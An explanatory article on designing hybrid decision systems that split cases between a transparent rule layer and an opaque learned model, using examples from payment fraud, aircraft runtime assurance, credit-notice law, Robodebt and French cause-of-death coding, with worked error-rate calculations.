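# Where to draw the handoff between a transparent rule layer and an opaque model

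## What the two layers are and how they can be joined

A hybrid decision system combines a rule layer with an opaque model. The rule layer is a set of explicit conditions that a person can read and replay on any past case to see why the system decided as it did. The opaque model is a learned model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, whose individual decisions nobody can trace back to readable conditions. The handoff, or boundary, is the point at which a decision passes from one layer to the other. Banks have to place that boundary when they screen payments, and so do engineers who let a learned controller fly an aircraft and developers who put filters around a language model.

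When a customer pays online by card, for example, the system has to accept the payment, decline it, or raise an alert so that a fraud analyst can review it. Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, lets each merchant write rules for this decision. According to Stripe's *Rules reference*, each rule has an action followed by a condition that compares an attribute of the payment with a value. One such rule could block every payment above 1,000 US dollars, and a merchant could check it against last month's payments by hand. Stripe also runs machine-learning systems, and its rules can refer to a risk level for each payment, such as normal or high. A merchant can't work out the risk level by hand, because it comes from a learned model and no short list of conditions would reproduce it.

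Rules are worth keeping alongside a model because they can hold knowledge that no training data contains. A merchant knows the internet address of its own call centre, and Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* offers a rule that allows all payments from there. But relying on rules alone has drawbacks. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraudsters change their habits until an alert rule that once caught fraud flags only legitimate payments. Systems also accumulate rules they don't need. The researchers, who work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, searched for rules that two clients could switch off. They kept the original performance with about half of the rules in one system and about a fifth in the other.

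A learned model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, and on complicated tasks it usually predicts better than rules do. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, argue that a simple rule could still replace the model on some cases with little or no loss of accuracy. In those cases, the rule that makes the decision also explains it. Wang and Lin object to using the model for every case and generating explanations afterwards, because such explanations only approximate what the model did, and two explanation methods can give different accounts of the same prediction.

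There is less agreement on how much accuracy the combination loses. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found that their hybrids performed as well as the opaque model alone, and sometimes better, which they attributed to the simple part limiting overfitting. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, say that earlier methods often keep the opaque model's accuracy only by sending it the vast majority of cases. They also point out that in noisy domains a single well-optimised decision tree can match the opaque model. No handoff is needed then, so it is worth checking for this before building two layers.

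### Counting the cases

Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 payments in a day and 20 of them are fraudulent. Two rules run in order. The first declines any payment from a card on a list of stolen cards. The second accepts any remaining payment under $10. The model accepts or declines everything else. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the terms.

| What decides | Cases | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
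|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-card rule | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Under-$10 rule | 390 | 388 | 0 | 2 |
| Opaque model | 600 | 587 | 11 | 2 |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 984 | 12 | 4 |

The system produces 12 false positives, which are legitimate payments it treats as fraud, and four false negatives, which are fraudulent payments it accepts. It stops the other 16 frauds. Aparício and colleagues count alerts together with declined payments, so a legitimate payment sent to an analyst is a false positive even if the analyst clears it.

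Rule coverage is the share of cases that the rule layer decides, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Research papers on hybrid models call this share "transparency". The residual is the set of cases that no rule decides, here the 600 payments that go to the model. The gate is the test that assigns each case to a layer. In this system, the test is whether either rule applies.

Rule precision is the share of a rule's own cases that it decides correctly. The stolen-card rule has a precision of 90% (9 of 10) and the under-$10 rule 99.5% (388 of 390). Comparing these figures directly is misleading because only 20 of the day's 1,000 payments are fraudulent. A rule that accepted every payment would be right 98% of the time, so 99.5% is only slightly better. The stolen-card rule is wrong in one of its ten cases but catches nine of the 20 frauds.

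### Three ways to join them

The merchant's system above puts the rules first. In Wang and Lin's description of this arrangement, an input goes to the rules, and if one applies, its answer is final and the model never runs. Otherwise the input goes to the model, whose answer is final. The model receives only the input and the fact that no rule applied.

Fraud departments commonly work the other way round, with the model first. Aparício and colleagues describe a model that gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud, and a rule engine that uses the score and the payment details to choose an action. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes the same order at retail banks. In both cases, the rules determine the final action. In the pure form of this arrangement, the rules can only veto the model's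 output.

Real rule engines tend to mix vetoes with other things. A rule that accepts any payment with a score below 0.5 has the last word in name only, since it does no more than turn the model's score into an action. Nor is every rule that looks like a veto really one. One of Stripe's worked examples has a rule that blocks payments over $1,000 and another that allows payments made within the United States at a normal risk level. Stripe evaluates allow rules before block rules, so a $1,500 domestic payment at normal risk goes through. A merchant who took the $1,000 limit for an absolute one would be wrong. (The bank that issued the card may still refuse the payment, so even Stripe's last word is not quite the last.)

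*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes a model-first design without a veto. The model's answer stands when its confidence is above 0.6, and learned rules decide the other cases. The rules therefore handle the cases where the model's confidence is low, whereas a rules-first design would usually give them the easy ones.

Control engineers use a third arrangement, runtime assurance, in which a monitor can override an unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human, that proposes commands. The monitor checks each command against the current state of the machine and passes it on unchanged unless safety is at stake, in which case a backup controller modifies or replaces it. In May 2016, for example,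 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a dive. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor of this kind has to do more than veto an action. A bank can simply decline a payment, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the monitor needs a working fallback and must switch to it while it can still keep the aircraft safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it has already left the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. The benefit of this design is that the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works inside. Engineers can replace the controller with a more complex one without verifying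 the monitor again, though Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller itself.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check establishes whether its output is in order, and a timer runs in case it never finishes. If the output is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead, so the combination always sorts correctly, even if the fast program fails. There may be no way to check that a flight controller's command is correct, so Sha's monitor checks whether the command would lead to a state the simple controller can still handle.

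### The formal definition

Ferry and colleagues define a hybrid model as a triplet: a complex model $h_c$, a simple model $h_s$, and a region $\Omega$ (omega) of the space of possible inputs. For an input $x$, the hybrid returns

$$
f(x) = \begin{cases} h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega, \\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The gate tests whether a case $x$ lies in the region $\Omega$. If it does, the rule layer decides the case; otherwise, the opaque model does. Rule coverage is the probability that a case falls in $\Omega$, estimated in practice by the fraction of dataset cases in $\Omega$. Coverage ranges from 0, where the opaque model decides every case, to 1, where the rule layer does.

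*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reprints a small example for COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The first rule predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. The second predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, and the third predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with one to three. Everyone else goes to a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. A fourth prior crime therefore moves a 40-year-old from a one-line rule to a decision that nobody can read. The rules themselves define $\Omega$ here, as the set of people to whom at least one rule applies, so anyone who adds or edits a rule also moves the boundary, perhaps without meaning to.

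A designer cannot decide where the region should end from accuracy alone. Ferry and colleagues show four toy hybrids that make identical predictions on every input but have four different regions. One of these hybrids may explain far more of its decisions than another, even though their error rates are the same.

The definition fits a rules-first system directly, but it fits a veto less well because the veto's gate may need the model's output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for models that can abstain. The component that decides whether to abstain can be a function $r(x)$ of the input alone, or a function $r(x, h)$ that also depends on the predictor $h$. A function of the input alone works with any predictor and avoids running it on rejected cases, but it cannot use the predictor's output to detect likely mistakes.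 If the gate depends on the model, a region of inputs still exists in principle, but nobody can work out its boundary from the rules, and retraining the model may shift it.

### Where the arrangements came from

The oldest idea behind hybrid models is the option not to answer. C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and related the error rate to the rejection rate; *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea back to Chow's work in 1957. The rule is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Chow's rule does not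 specify what happens to a rejected case; a hybrid model sends it to a second model.

The monitor and fallback grew out of the problem of upgrading factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never installed a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not help, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, and a bug in an upgraded majority brings down the system. Their Simplex architecture can keep a trusted safety controller beside the new one. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to put bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and they report that control could improve but not get worse. Sha later called the principle "using simplicity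 to control complexity" and found it in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range that a simpler one, derived from the 747, can stabilise.

Cascades came from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) used one to find faces quickly in images, where almost every patch is not a face. They trained 38 stages in sequence. Any stage could reject a patch, and only patches that passed every stage counted as faces. The full detector had over 6,000 features but evaluated an average of only ten per patch on a difficult test set. Every stage was learned, so this was not strictly a rule layer, but rules and a model can divide the work in the same way. Viola and Jones also noted that the patches that survive the early stages are harder than typical ones. The cases that a good set of rules passes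 on to a model should also be harder than typical ones.

Work on hybrids of readable and opaque models is more recent. Heile and colleagues credit Tong Wang with introducing these hybrids, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers work from 2020 onwards on methods that learn the rules from data. Heile and colleagues' own design is structured like a cascade, with several small decision trees that each either answer or defer to the next, and the opaque model last.

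## Deciding which cases rules should settle and which layer has the last word

A designer can assign many decisions to a rule or to the model before measuring any error rates. Some belong with a rule even if a model would get slightly more of them right, while others belong with the model even if a rule looks neat in theory.

### Reasons to use a rule

If a customer disputes a decision months later, someone has to work out how it was made. If a rule made it, that person needs the details of the case and the rule as it stood that day. They may also need old data that the rule used. The stolen-card rule in the earlier example may give a different answer once the list of stolen cards has changed, so the bank has to keep old copies of both the rule and the list. A bank can also rerun an opaque model if it has kept the old version, but it will get the same score without any condition that the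 customer could dispute.

The person affected may also have a right to specific reasons, as applicants for credit do in the United States. A rule supplies the reason directly if it tests facts about the applicant. The applicant learns nothing useful from a rule such as "Decline if the model's score is below 0.5", even though it is readable.

Irreversible mistakes are another reason to use a rule. The owner of a model that errs in one case out of 1,000 can't choose which case that will be. If someone can describe the forbidden action in advance, a rule can stop it every time the description fits. For example, a company might let a model approve refunds but require a person's approval before the system permanently deletes an account. The rule should hold back the irreversible step rather than take it, because a rule that deletes accounts by itself can also make permanent mistakes, and will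 repeat them on every account that meets its conditions.

Speed matters when a payment or a control command needs an answer within milliseconds. Suppose the rules take 1 millisecond and the model takes 50. In the earlier example the rules settled 400 of 1,000 payments, so running them first cuts the average time from 50 milliseconds to 31. But the other 600 payments now take 51 milliseconds, so running the rules first doesn't help meet a deadline that applies to every payment. To meet one, the system needs either rules that can answer every case or a timer that triggers a default answer.

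### When a rule is the wrong tool

Sometimes nobody can write down the condition for a rule. People recognise a face at once but can't list the pixel values that make it one, so Viola and Jones trained their face detector on examples. The problem is harder to spot when a draft rule contains a word such as "unusual" or "suspicious". One quick check is to have two experts separately apply the draft to the same 50 cases. If they often disagree, the rule still depends on a judgement that nobody has put into words.

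A rule may also use too few facts. The under-$10 rule checks one payment at a time, so it accepts 20 payments of $9 from the same card within an hour. The merchant could add a limit on recent payments, then an exception for vending machines, then another for public transport. Each addition fixes a mistake, but eventually nobody can read the rule layer as a whole, and readability was the main reason for having one.

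Circumstances can change faster than people revise the rules, as with the outdated fraud alerts that Aparício and colleagues described. Models also go out of date, but a team can retrain a model on recent cases every week, whereas a rule stays the same until someone notices the problem. Rules are quicker to update when the change is itself a decision, such as a government ban on payments to a company. A bank can add a rule the same day, while a model would need examples that don't exist yet.

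### Rules first or a veto

When there is only one rule, it matters less whether the rule runs before the model or vetoes the model's decisions afterward. For example, a rule that declines every payment above $1,000 declines the same payments in either position, and the model decides the rest. If the rule runs last, the model also scores the payments that the rule will decline, but customers get the same decisions.

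Running the rule first saves computation and keeps the rule working when the model is down. Running it last leaves a record of what the model would have done with each payment the rule declined. A rules-first system can collect the same record by running the model in shadow mode, where its output is logged but not acted on.

The order does matter when a rule's condition concerns the model's output. A check that a list is in order can run only after the sorting program has finished, and a monitor can check a flight command only after the controller has proposed it, so these rules have to be vetoes. A veto is also easier to write, because the writer needs to know only that an output is unacceptable, not what the right answer would have been.

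The errors a rule can add also depend on which way it can change the decision. A rule that can only turn acceptances into refusals may add false positives, but it can't add false negatives. A rule that can only turn refusals into acceptances has the opposite effect. The rule that allows every payment from a merchant's call centre is of the second kind, so it will let through any fraud committed from that address, whatever the model's score. A designer who fears one type of error much more than the other can limit the rule to changes that can't add the type they fear more.

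A rule-based veto can explain only the decisions it overturns, which may be very few. The opaque model still makes all the others. When people have a right to an explanation, rules that run first and settle whole cases are usually more useful.

### Defaults, disagreements and failures

When no rule matches, a system can allow the case, refuse it or pass it on. A hybrid system normally passes it to the model, but still needs a default for when the model is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

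The best default depends on whether dangerous or safe actions are easier to list completely. Allowing everything except listed dangers lets through any danger the rule writers forgot, while refusing everything except listed safe actions blocks any safe action they forgot until someone complains. Refusing by default suits a program that needs only a dozen permitted actions, but it would be a poor choice for a shop whose customers are nearly all honest.

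When information is missing, the system should also be able to ask for it. The *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on US lenders' duty to notify credit applicants, includes this option. If an application is incomplete and the lender has too little data to decide, the lender may refuse it as incomplete or write to ask for what is missing. If the lender has enough data to decide, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal. A rule that refuses every application with an empty field as incomplete would therefore conflict with the commentary whenever the lender didn't need that field to decide.

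When two rules conflict, their order determines the outcome, as with Stripe's allow and block rules. Swapping the two rules in the earlier example would make the system start accepting $8 payments from stolen cards, even though the wording of both rules would stay the same.

A rule and a model can also disagree, but nobody sees this in a rules-first system, because the model never runs on the cases that the rules settle. The designer should decide in advance which one wins, based on why the rule exists. A rule that enforces a legal duty or prevents an irreversible mistake should win however confident the model is. If the rule is only a rough guess at the right answer, it shouldn't win by default, and the designer should compare the errors that the rule and the model make on the disputed cases. Until that comparison is done, a person can review the disagreements if there are few enough.

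Designers also need to decide what happens when a layer fails. A timer, like the one in Sha's sorting example, can easily detect a model that crashes or runs late. The system can then use a simpler rule, hold the case or apply its default. A broken rule is harder to notice. If the list of stolen cards fails to load, the stolen-card rule matches nothing, and every payment passes to the next stage as if it had been checked. The software should distinguish "the condition is false" from "the condition could not be tested". For a veto, the second result should normally block the action, since a veto that lapses without warning gives no protection. In an aircraft, the fallback controller takes over instead.

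Delaying a decision is often better than guessing. Under the same CFPB commentary, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender whose model is down for an afternoon therefore does not need to refuse applicants by default, and it would struggle to state a proper reason if it did.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

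Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Citing internal policies or telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough under section 1002.9(b). Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

The commentary also covers systems with two parts, where the position of the handoff affects what the lender must tell the applicant. If a system automatically refuses an application because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact. If a scoring system refuses the application, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed, even if the scoring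 system used some of the same factors. If the application falls in a grey band where the score doesn't decide the outcome, and a person reviews and refuses it, the reasons must come from both parts.

The drafters had a scoring system and a human reviewer in mind, but their provisions on automatic refusals and on scoring also work fairly well for a lender that combines a rule layer with a neural network. The lender needs to log which layer refused each applicant, because a plausible reason from the wrong layer would not comply.

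None of this requires a lender to use rules. The lender may list "length of residence" in the notice without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. One method in the commentary is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and lenders may use other methods that give substantially similar results. This comparison is straightforward with a scorecard that awards points for each factor. An opaque model may have no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence, and Wang and Lin's objection to explanations generated afterwards applies.

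The CFPB took a firmer position in 2022, when it issued a circular saying that lenders could not use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The bureau withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons.

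A later rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), changed other parts of the regulation but not the duty to give reasons. It ended liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy harms one protected group much more than others without a legitimate justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

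Two organisations sued over all three changes on 29 October, according to the National Consumer Law Center announcement *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A lender should not treat the law on disparate impact as settled while that case is open. The Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. Disparate impact matters for rules as much as for models, because a readable condition such as a minimum length of residence can exclude one group far more often than another.

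State law may require more. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct mistakes.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

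Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present law as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or decisions necessary for a contract. Article 22 does not distinguish between a readable rule and a neural network. Moving a refusal from the model to the rule layer makes it easier to explain, but the decision is still fully automated.

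The European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations over the final law come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so for now designers have to work with Article 22 as it stands.

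The EU AI Act covers some rule systems but not others. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) puts software that follows fixed, human-programmed instructions outside the definition. The definition includes a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions. It also includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis because they draw conclusions from the knowledge they contain, even though doctors encoded that knowledge.

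A short list of rules that an algorithm learns from data therefore probably counts as AI even if anyone can read it, because the rules were not defined solely by people. A hybrid system can still fall under the Act when rules settle most of its cases, since the guidelines call for an assessment of each system's specific architecture and functions, and a learned model that decides the remaining cases is part of that architecture. Meeting the definition may change little in practice, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

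The line between the two groups is disputed. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples in the draft version and says they magnified the confusion over human-defined rules. The guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating probabilities. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers such a method when it helps decide who receives public benefits.

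The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. They also predate the latest amendments to the Act, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). A firm that plans to rely on the exclusion for human-defined rules should check the amended text.

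### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a notorious failure of a simple rule, with no opaque model involved. The Department of Human Services built it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which took a person's annual income from tax records and treated it as if they had earned it evenly through the year.

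Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each. The student truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they failed to declare A$13,000. These figures are invented, but Peter Whiteford, an expert witness, describes the same fault in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and the academic year doesn't match the tax year. Whiteford also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

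The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The government also cut to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

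Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered that report in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted Holmes's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Refunds could not undo all of the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

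Anyone could read the rule. Tribunals struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, Community Legal Centres Australia notes, and public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. According to The New Daily, the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal. A readable rule makes a mistake easier to find and prove, but someone still needs the duty and the power to switch the rule off. A designer can name an owner for each rule and have the system suspend the rule after a set number of successful appeals, until the owner has reviewed it.

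Replacing the averaging rule with a model would not have solved the problem if the model had received the same annual figure, because that figure didn't show when each person had earned the money. A mismatch between tax records and reported income could have been a reasonable way to choose cases to examine, with payslips or bank records settling whether anyone owed anything. The scheme used the averaged figure in place of that evidence.

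The EU's AI Act might not cover a scheme like this one, even though deciding who is eligible for public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Averaging by a fixed formula looks like the human-programmed processing that the European Commission's guidelines exclude. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if no person took a real part in the decision.

### Choosing an arrangement

More than one row of this table can apply to the same decision.

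| Situation | Arrangement | If no rule matches or a layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks a fact that the decision depends on | Neither layer decides | Ask for the fact and take no action against the person meanwhile |
| A known action would cause irreversible harm | Veto on that action | Block it, or switch to a fallback if the system can't stop |
| The person has a right to specific reasons, and the condition can be written down | Rules first, with a log of which layer decided | Pass to the model, using a tested method for finding its reasons |
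| The answer is due before the model can finish | Rules alone | Use the default whose mistakes are easiest to undo |
| Nobody can write the condition down, or it changes faster than people can revise it | Model, with vetoes where needed | Hold the case or send it to a person |
| A rule and the model could both do the job | Whichever makes less costly errors on those cases | Pass to the other layer |

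## Estimating how moving the boundary changes risk

To find out whether a rule or the model makes errors that are less serious on the same cases, a designer has to estimate how the whole system's error rate would change if those cases were moved across the boundary.

Each case goes to exactly one layer, so the system's errors are the rules' errors plus the model's errors. Wang and Lin write the error of their hybrids this way, and they count the model's mistakes only on cases that no rule covers. Let $C$ be rule coverage, $e_r$ the share of covered cases that the rules get wrong, and $e_m^{\text{res}}$ the share of the residual that the model gets wrong. The error rate of the system is then

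$$
E = C\,e_r + (1 - C)\,e_m^{\text{res}}.
$$

In the earlier payment example, the rules made three errors on 400 payments and the model made 13 on 600. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.75% + 0.6 × 2.17%, or 1.6%, which matches the 16 errors in 1,000 payments.

### Why the model's average error gives the wrong answer

A team that has tested its model usually knows the model's average error over all cases. Using that average for $e_m^{\text{res}}$ usually underestimates the model's error on the residual, because the average includes the covered cases, which the model no longer decides and which tend to be easier.

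Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases. The model gets 1% wrong on 80,000 easy cases and 16% wrong on 20,000 hard ones. On its own, it makes 800 + 3,200 = 4,000 errors, or 4%. A designer then writes rules that settle all the easy cases with an error of 1.5%. Using the model's average error, the designer would estimate

$$
0.8 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 2.0\%,
$$

which suggests that the rules halve the error rate. With the model's error on the hard cases, the result is

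$$
0.8 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 16\% = 4.4\%.
$$

The system has become slightly worse, because it makes 1,200 errors on the easy cases instead of 800 and the same 3,200 on the hard ones. The model's measured error rate has also jumped from 4% to 16%, although nobody has changed the model.

You can get the same answer more quickly by looking only at the cases that move from the model to the rules, since the error on all other cases stays the same. The change in system error is the share of cases moved times the difference between the rules' error rate and the model's on those cases. Here that is 0.8 × (1.5% − 1%), an increase of 0.4 percentage points.

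The average would be safe to use if the model made mistakes equally often on covered and residual cases. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, define a measure of how far a model's errors depart from an even spread. For each region of inputs, they take the model's errors there as a share of all cases and subtract the share that an even spread would put there. The measure is the largest sum of positive differences that any division of the inputs gives. For the division into easy and hard cases, the only positive difference is 3.2% − 0.8% = 2.4 percentage points on the hard cases, which is exactly how far the estimate of 2.0% falls short of the true 4.4%.

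France uses a system of this kind to code causes of death. At CépiDc, the national centre for these statistics, a rule-based program called Iris/Muse first tries to assign each death certificate a code for the underlying cause. A neural network codes most of the certificates that the rules reject, and people code the others. *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system on 958,679 past certificates. The rules coded 59.2% of them, and the main network's first answer was right for 79.2% of the rest. If every certificate coded by the rules counts as correct, the combined accuracy is 0.592 + 0.408 × 0.792, or 91.5%, the figure the centre reports. Hand coding and a second network that chooses between candidate answers raise this to 96.6%.

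*A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model for Prediction of Underlying Cause* (Falissard, Morgand and colleagues, 2020) reported that an earlier network from the same centre was right on 97.8% of all certificates. Using that average for the residual would have given a predicted overall accuracy of 99.1%. The difference is not entirely because the residual is harder, since the earlier network received diagnoses that were already coded, while the later one works from the doctor's own words.

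### Comparing the rule and the model on the same slice

A slice is a group of cases that a readable condition picks out, such as all payments from returning customers. Suppose the designer in the 100,000-case example finds a rule for a slice containing 10,000 of the hard cases. The rule is wrong on 10% of them, and the model is wrong on 12%. Giving this slice to the rule removes 200 errors, and the system's error falls from 4.4% to 4.2%. The model's own error rate rises again, to 20%, because the 10,000 cases it still decides are the hardest.

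| Cases the rules decide | Rule coverage | Rule errors | Model errors | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 4,000 | 4.0% |
| All easy cases | 80% | 1,200 | 3,200 | 4.4% |
| All easy cases and 10,000 hard ones | 90% | 2,200 | 2,000 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 hard cases only | 10% | 1,000 | 2,800 | 3.8% |

A team that wanted the fewest errors would get both decisions wrong if it required 95% precision from every rule. It would accept the rules for easy cases, which have 98.5% precision but add 400 errors, and reject the rule for hard cases, which has only 90% precision but removes 200 errors. To match the model, a rule needs 99% precision on the easy cases but only 80% on the last 10,000 hard ones, so no single precision threshold suits both.

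Rules can beat a model on difficult cases when the difficulty comes from an exception that someone has written down. Falissard and colleagues found that 30% of the French network's mistakes in a sample reviewed by a medical expert involved exceptions in the coding rules, such as codes that can never serve as an underlying cause. A rule can state such an exception exactly, whereas a network has to learn it from examples, which may be very few.

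In the same study, the accuracy figures for Iris and the network cover different sets of certificates. Iris was right on 92.5% of the certificates it accepted, while the network's 97.8% also covers the ones Iris rejected. If the rejected certificates are harder, these figures understate the network's lead on the accepted ones. The study also gives Iris a score of 74.5%, which counts every rejection as an error. In a hybrid, rejected certificates go to the model, so that score is little help in deciding where to put the boundary. A comparison of the two on accepted certificates only, by disease group, is more useful. Iris did better only on eye diseases, and the test set contained just three deaths in that group, too few to support a conclusion.

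### Putting a price on unexplained decisions

In the example, using rules instead of the model for the easy cases makes 80,000 decisions readable but adds 400 errors, or one per 200 readable decisions. The model would be the better choice for these cases if only errors mattered, but some organisations would accept the extra errors to keep the decisions readable.

Schwartz and colleagues express the choice as a price, $\lambda$ (lambda), for each case that goes to the model. They minimise the system's error rate plus $\lambda$ times the share of cases the model decides. Ferry and colleagues include a similar price in their objective, along with a penalty for complicated rules. Once the slices are fixed, the total is a sum over them, so a designer can decide each slice separately. This gives a marginal test: hand a slice $s$ to the model only if

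$$
e_m(s) + \lambda < e_r(s),
$$

where $e_m(s)$ and $e_r(s)$ are the error rates of the model and the rule on that slice. For the easy cases, the break-even price is 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005. At a higher price the rules should keep them, and at a lower price the model should take them. The rule for 10,000 hard cases passes at any price because it also makes fewer errors.

The test resembles Chow's rule for rejecting cases, except that Chow's penalty is the same for every rejection. In a hybrid, the penalty for handing a case to the model is $\lambda$ plus the model's error on that case. A rule that is wrong on 30% of its cases should therefore keep them if the model is also wrong on 30% of them.

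Even a very small penalty for opacity favours the rule on slices where it is nearly as accurate as the model. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) reports such slices in its experiments.

The designer should apply the test to each rule separately, because an average over the rule layer can hide a bad rule. Suppose the 1.5% error on easy cases comes from two rules with 40,000 cases each, one wrong on 0.5% and the other on 2.5%, and the model is wrong on 1% of each group. Keeping the first rule and dropping the second brings the system's error down to 3.8%, with 40% of decisions still readable. If rules run in order, each case counts towards the rule that decides it. Removing a rule may send some of its cases to a later rule rather than to the model, so the designer has to recount after each change.

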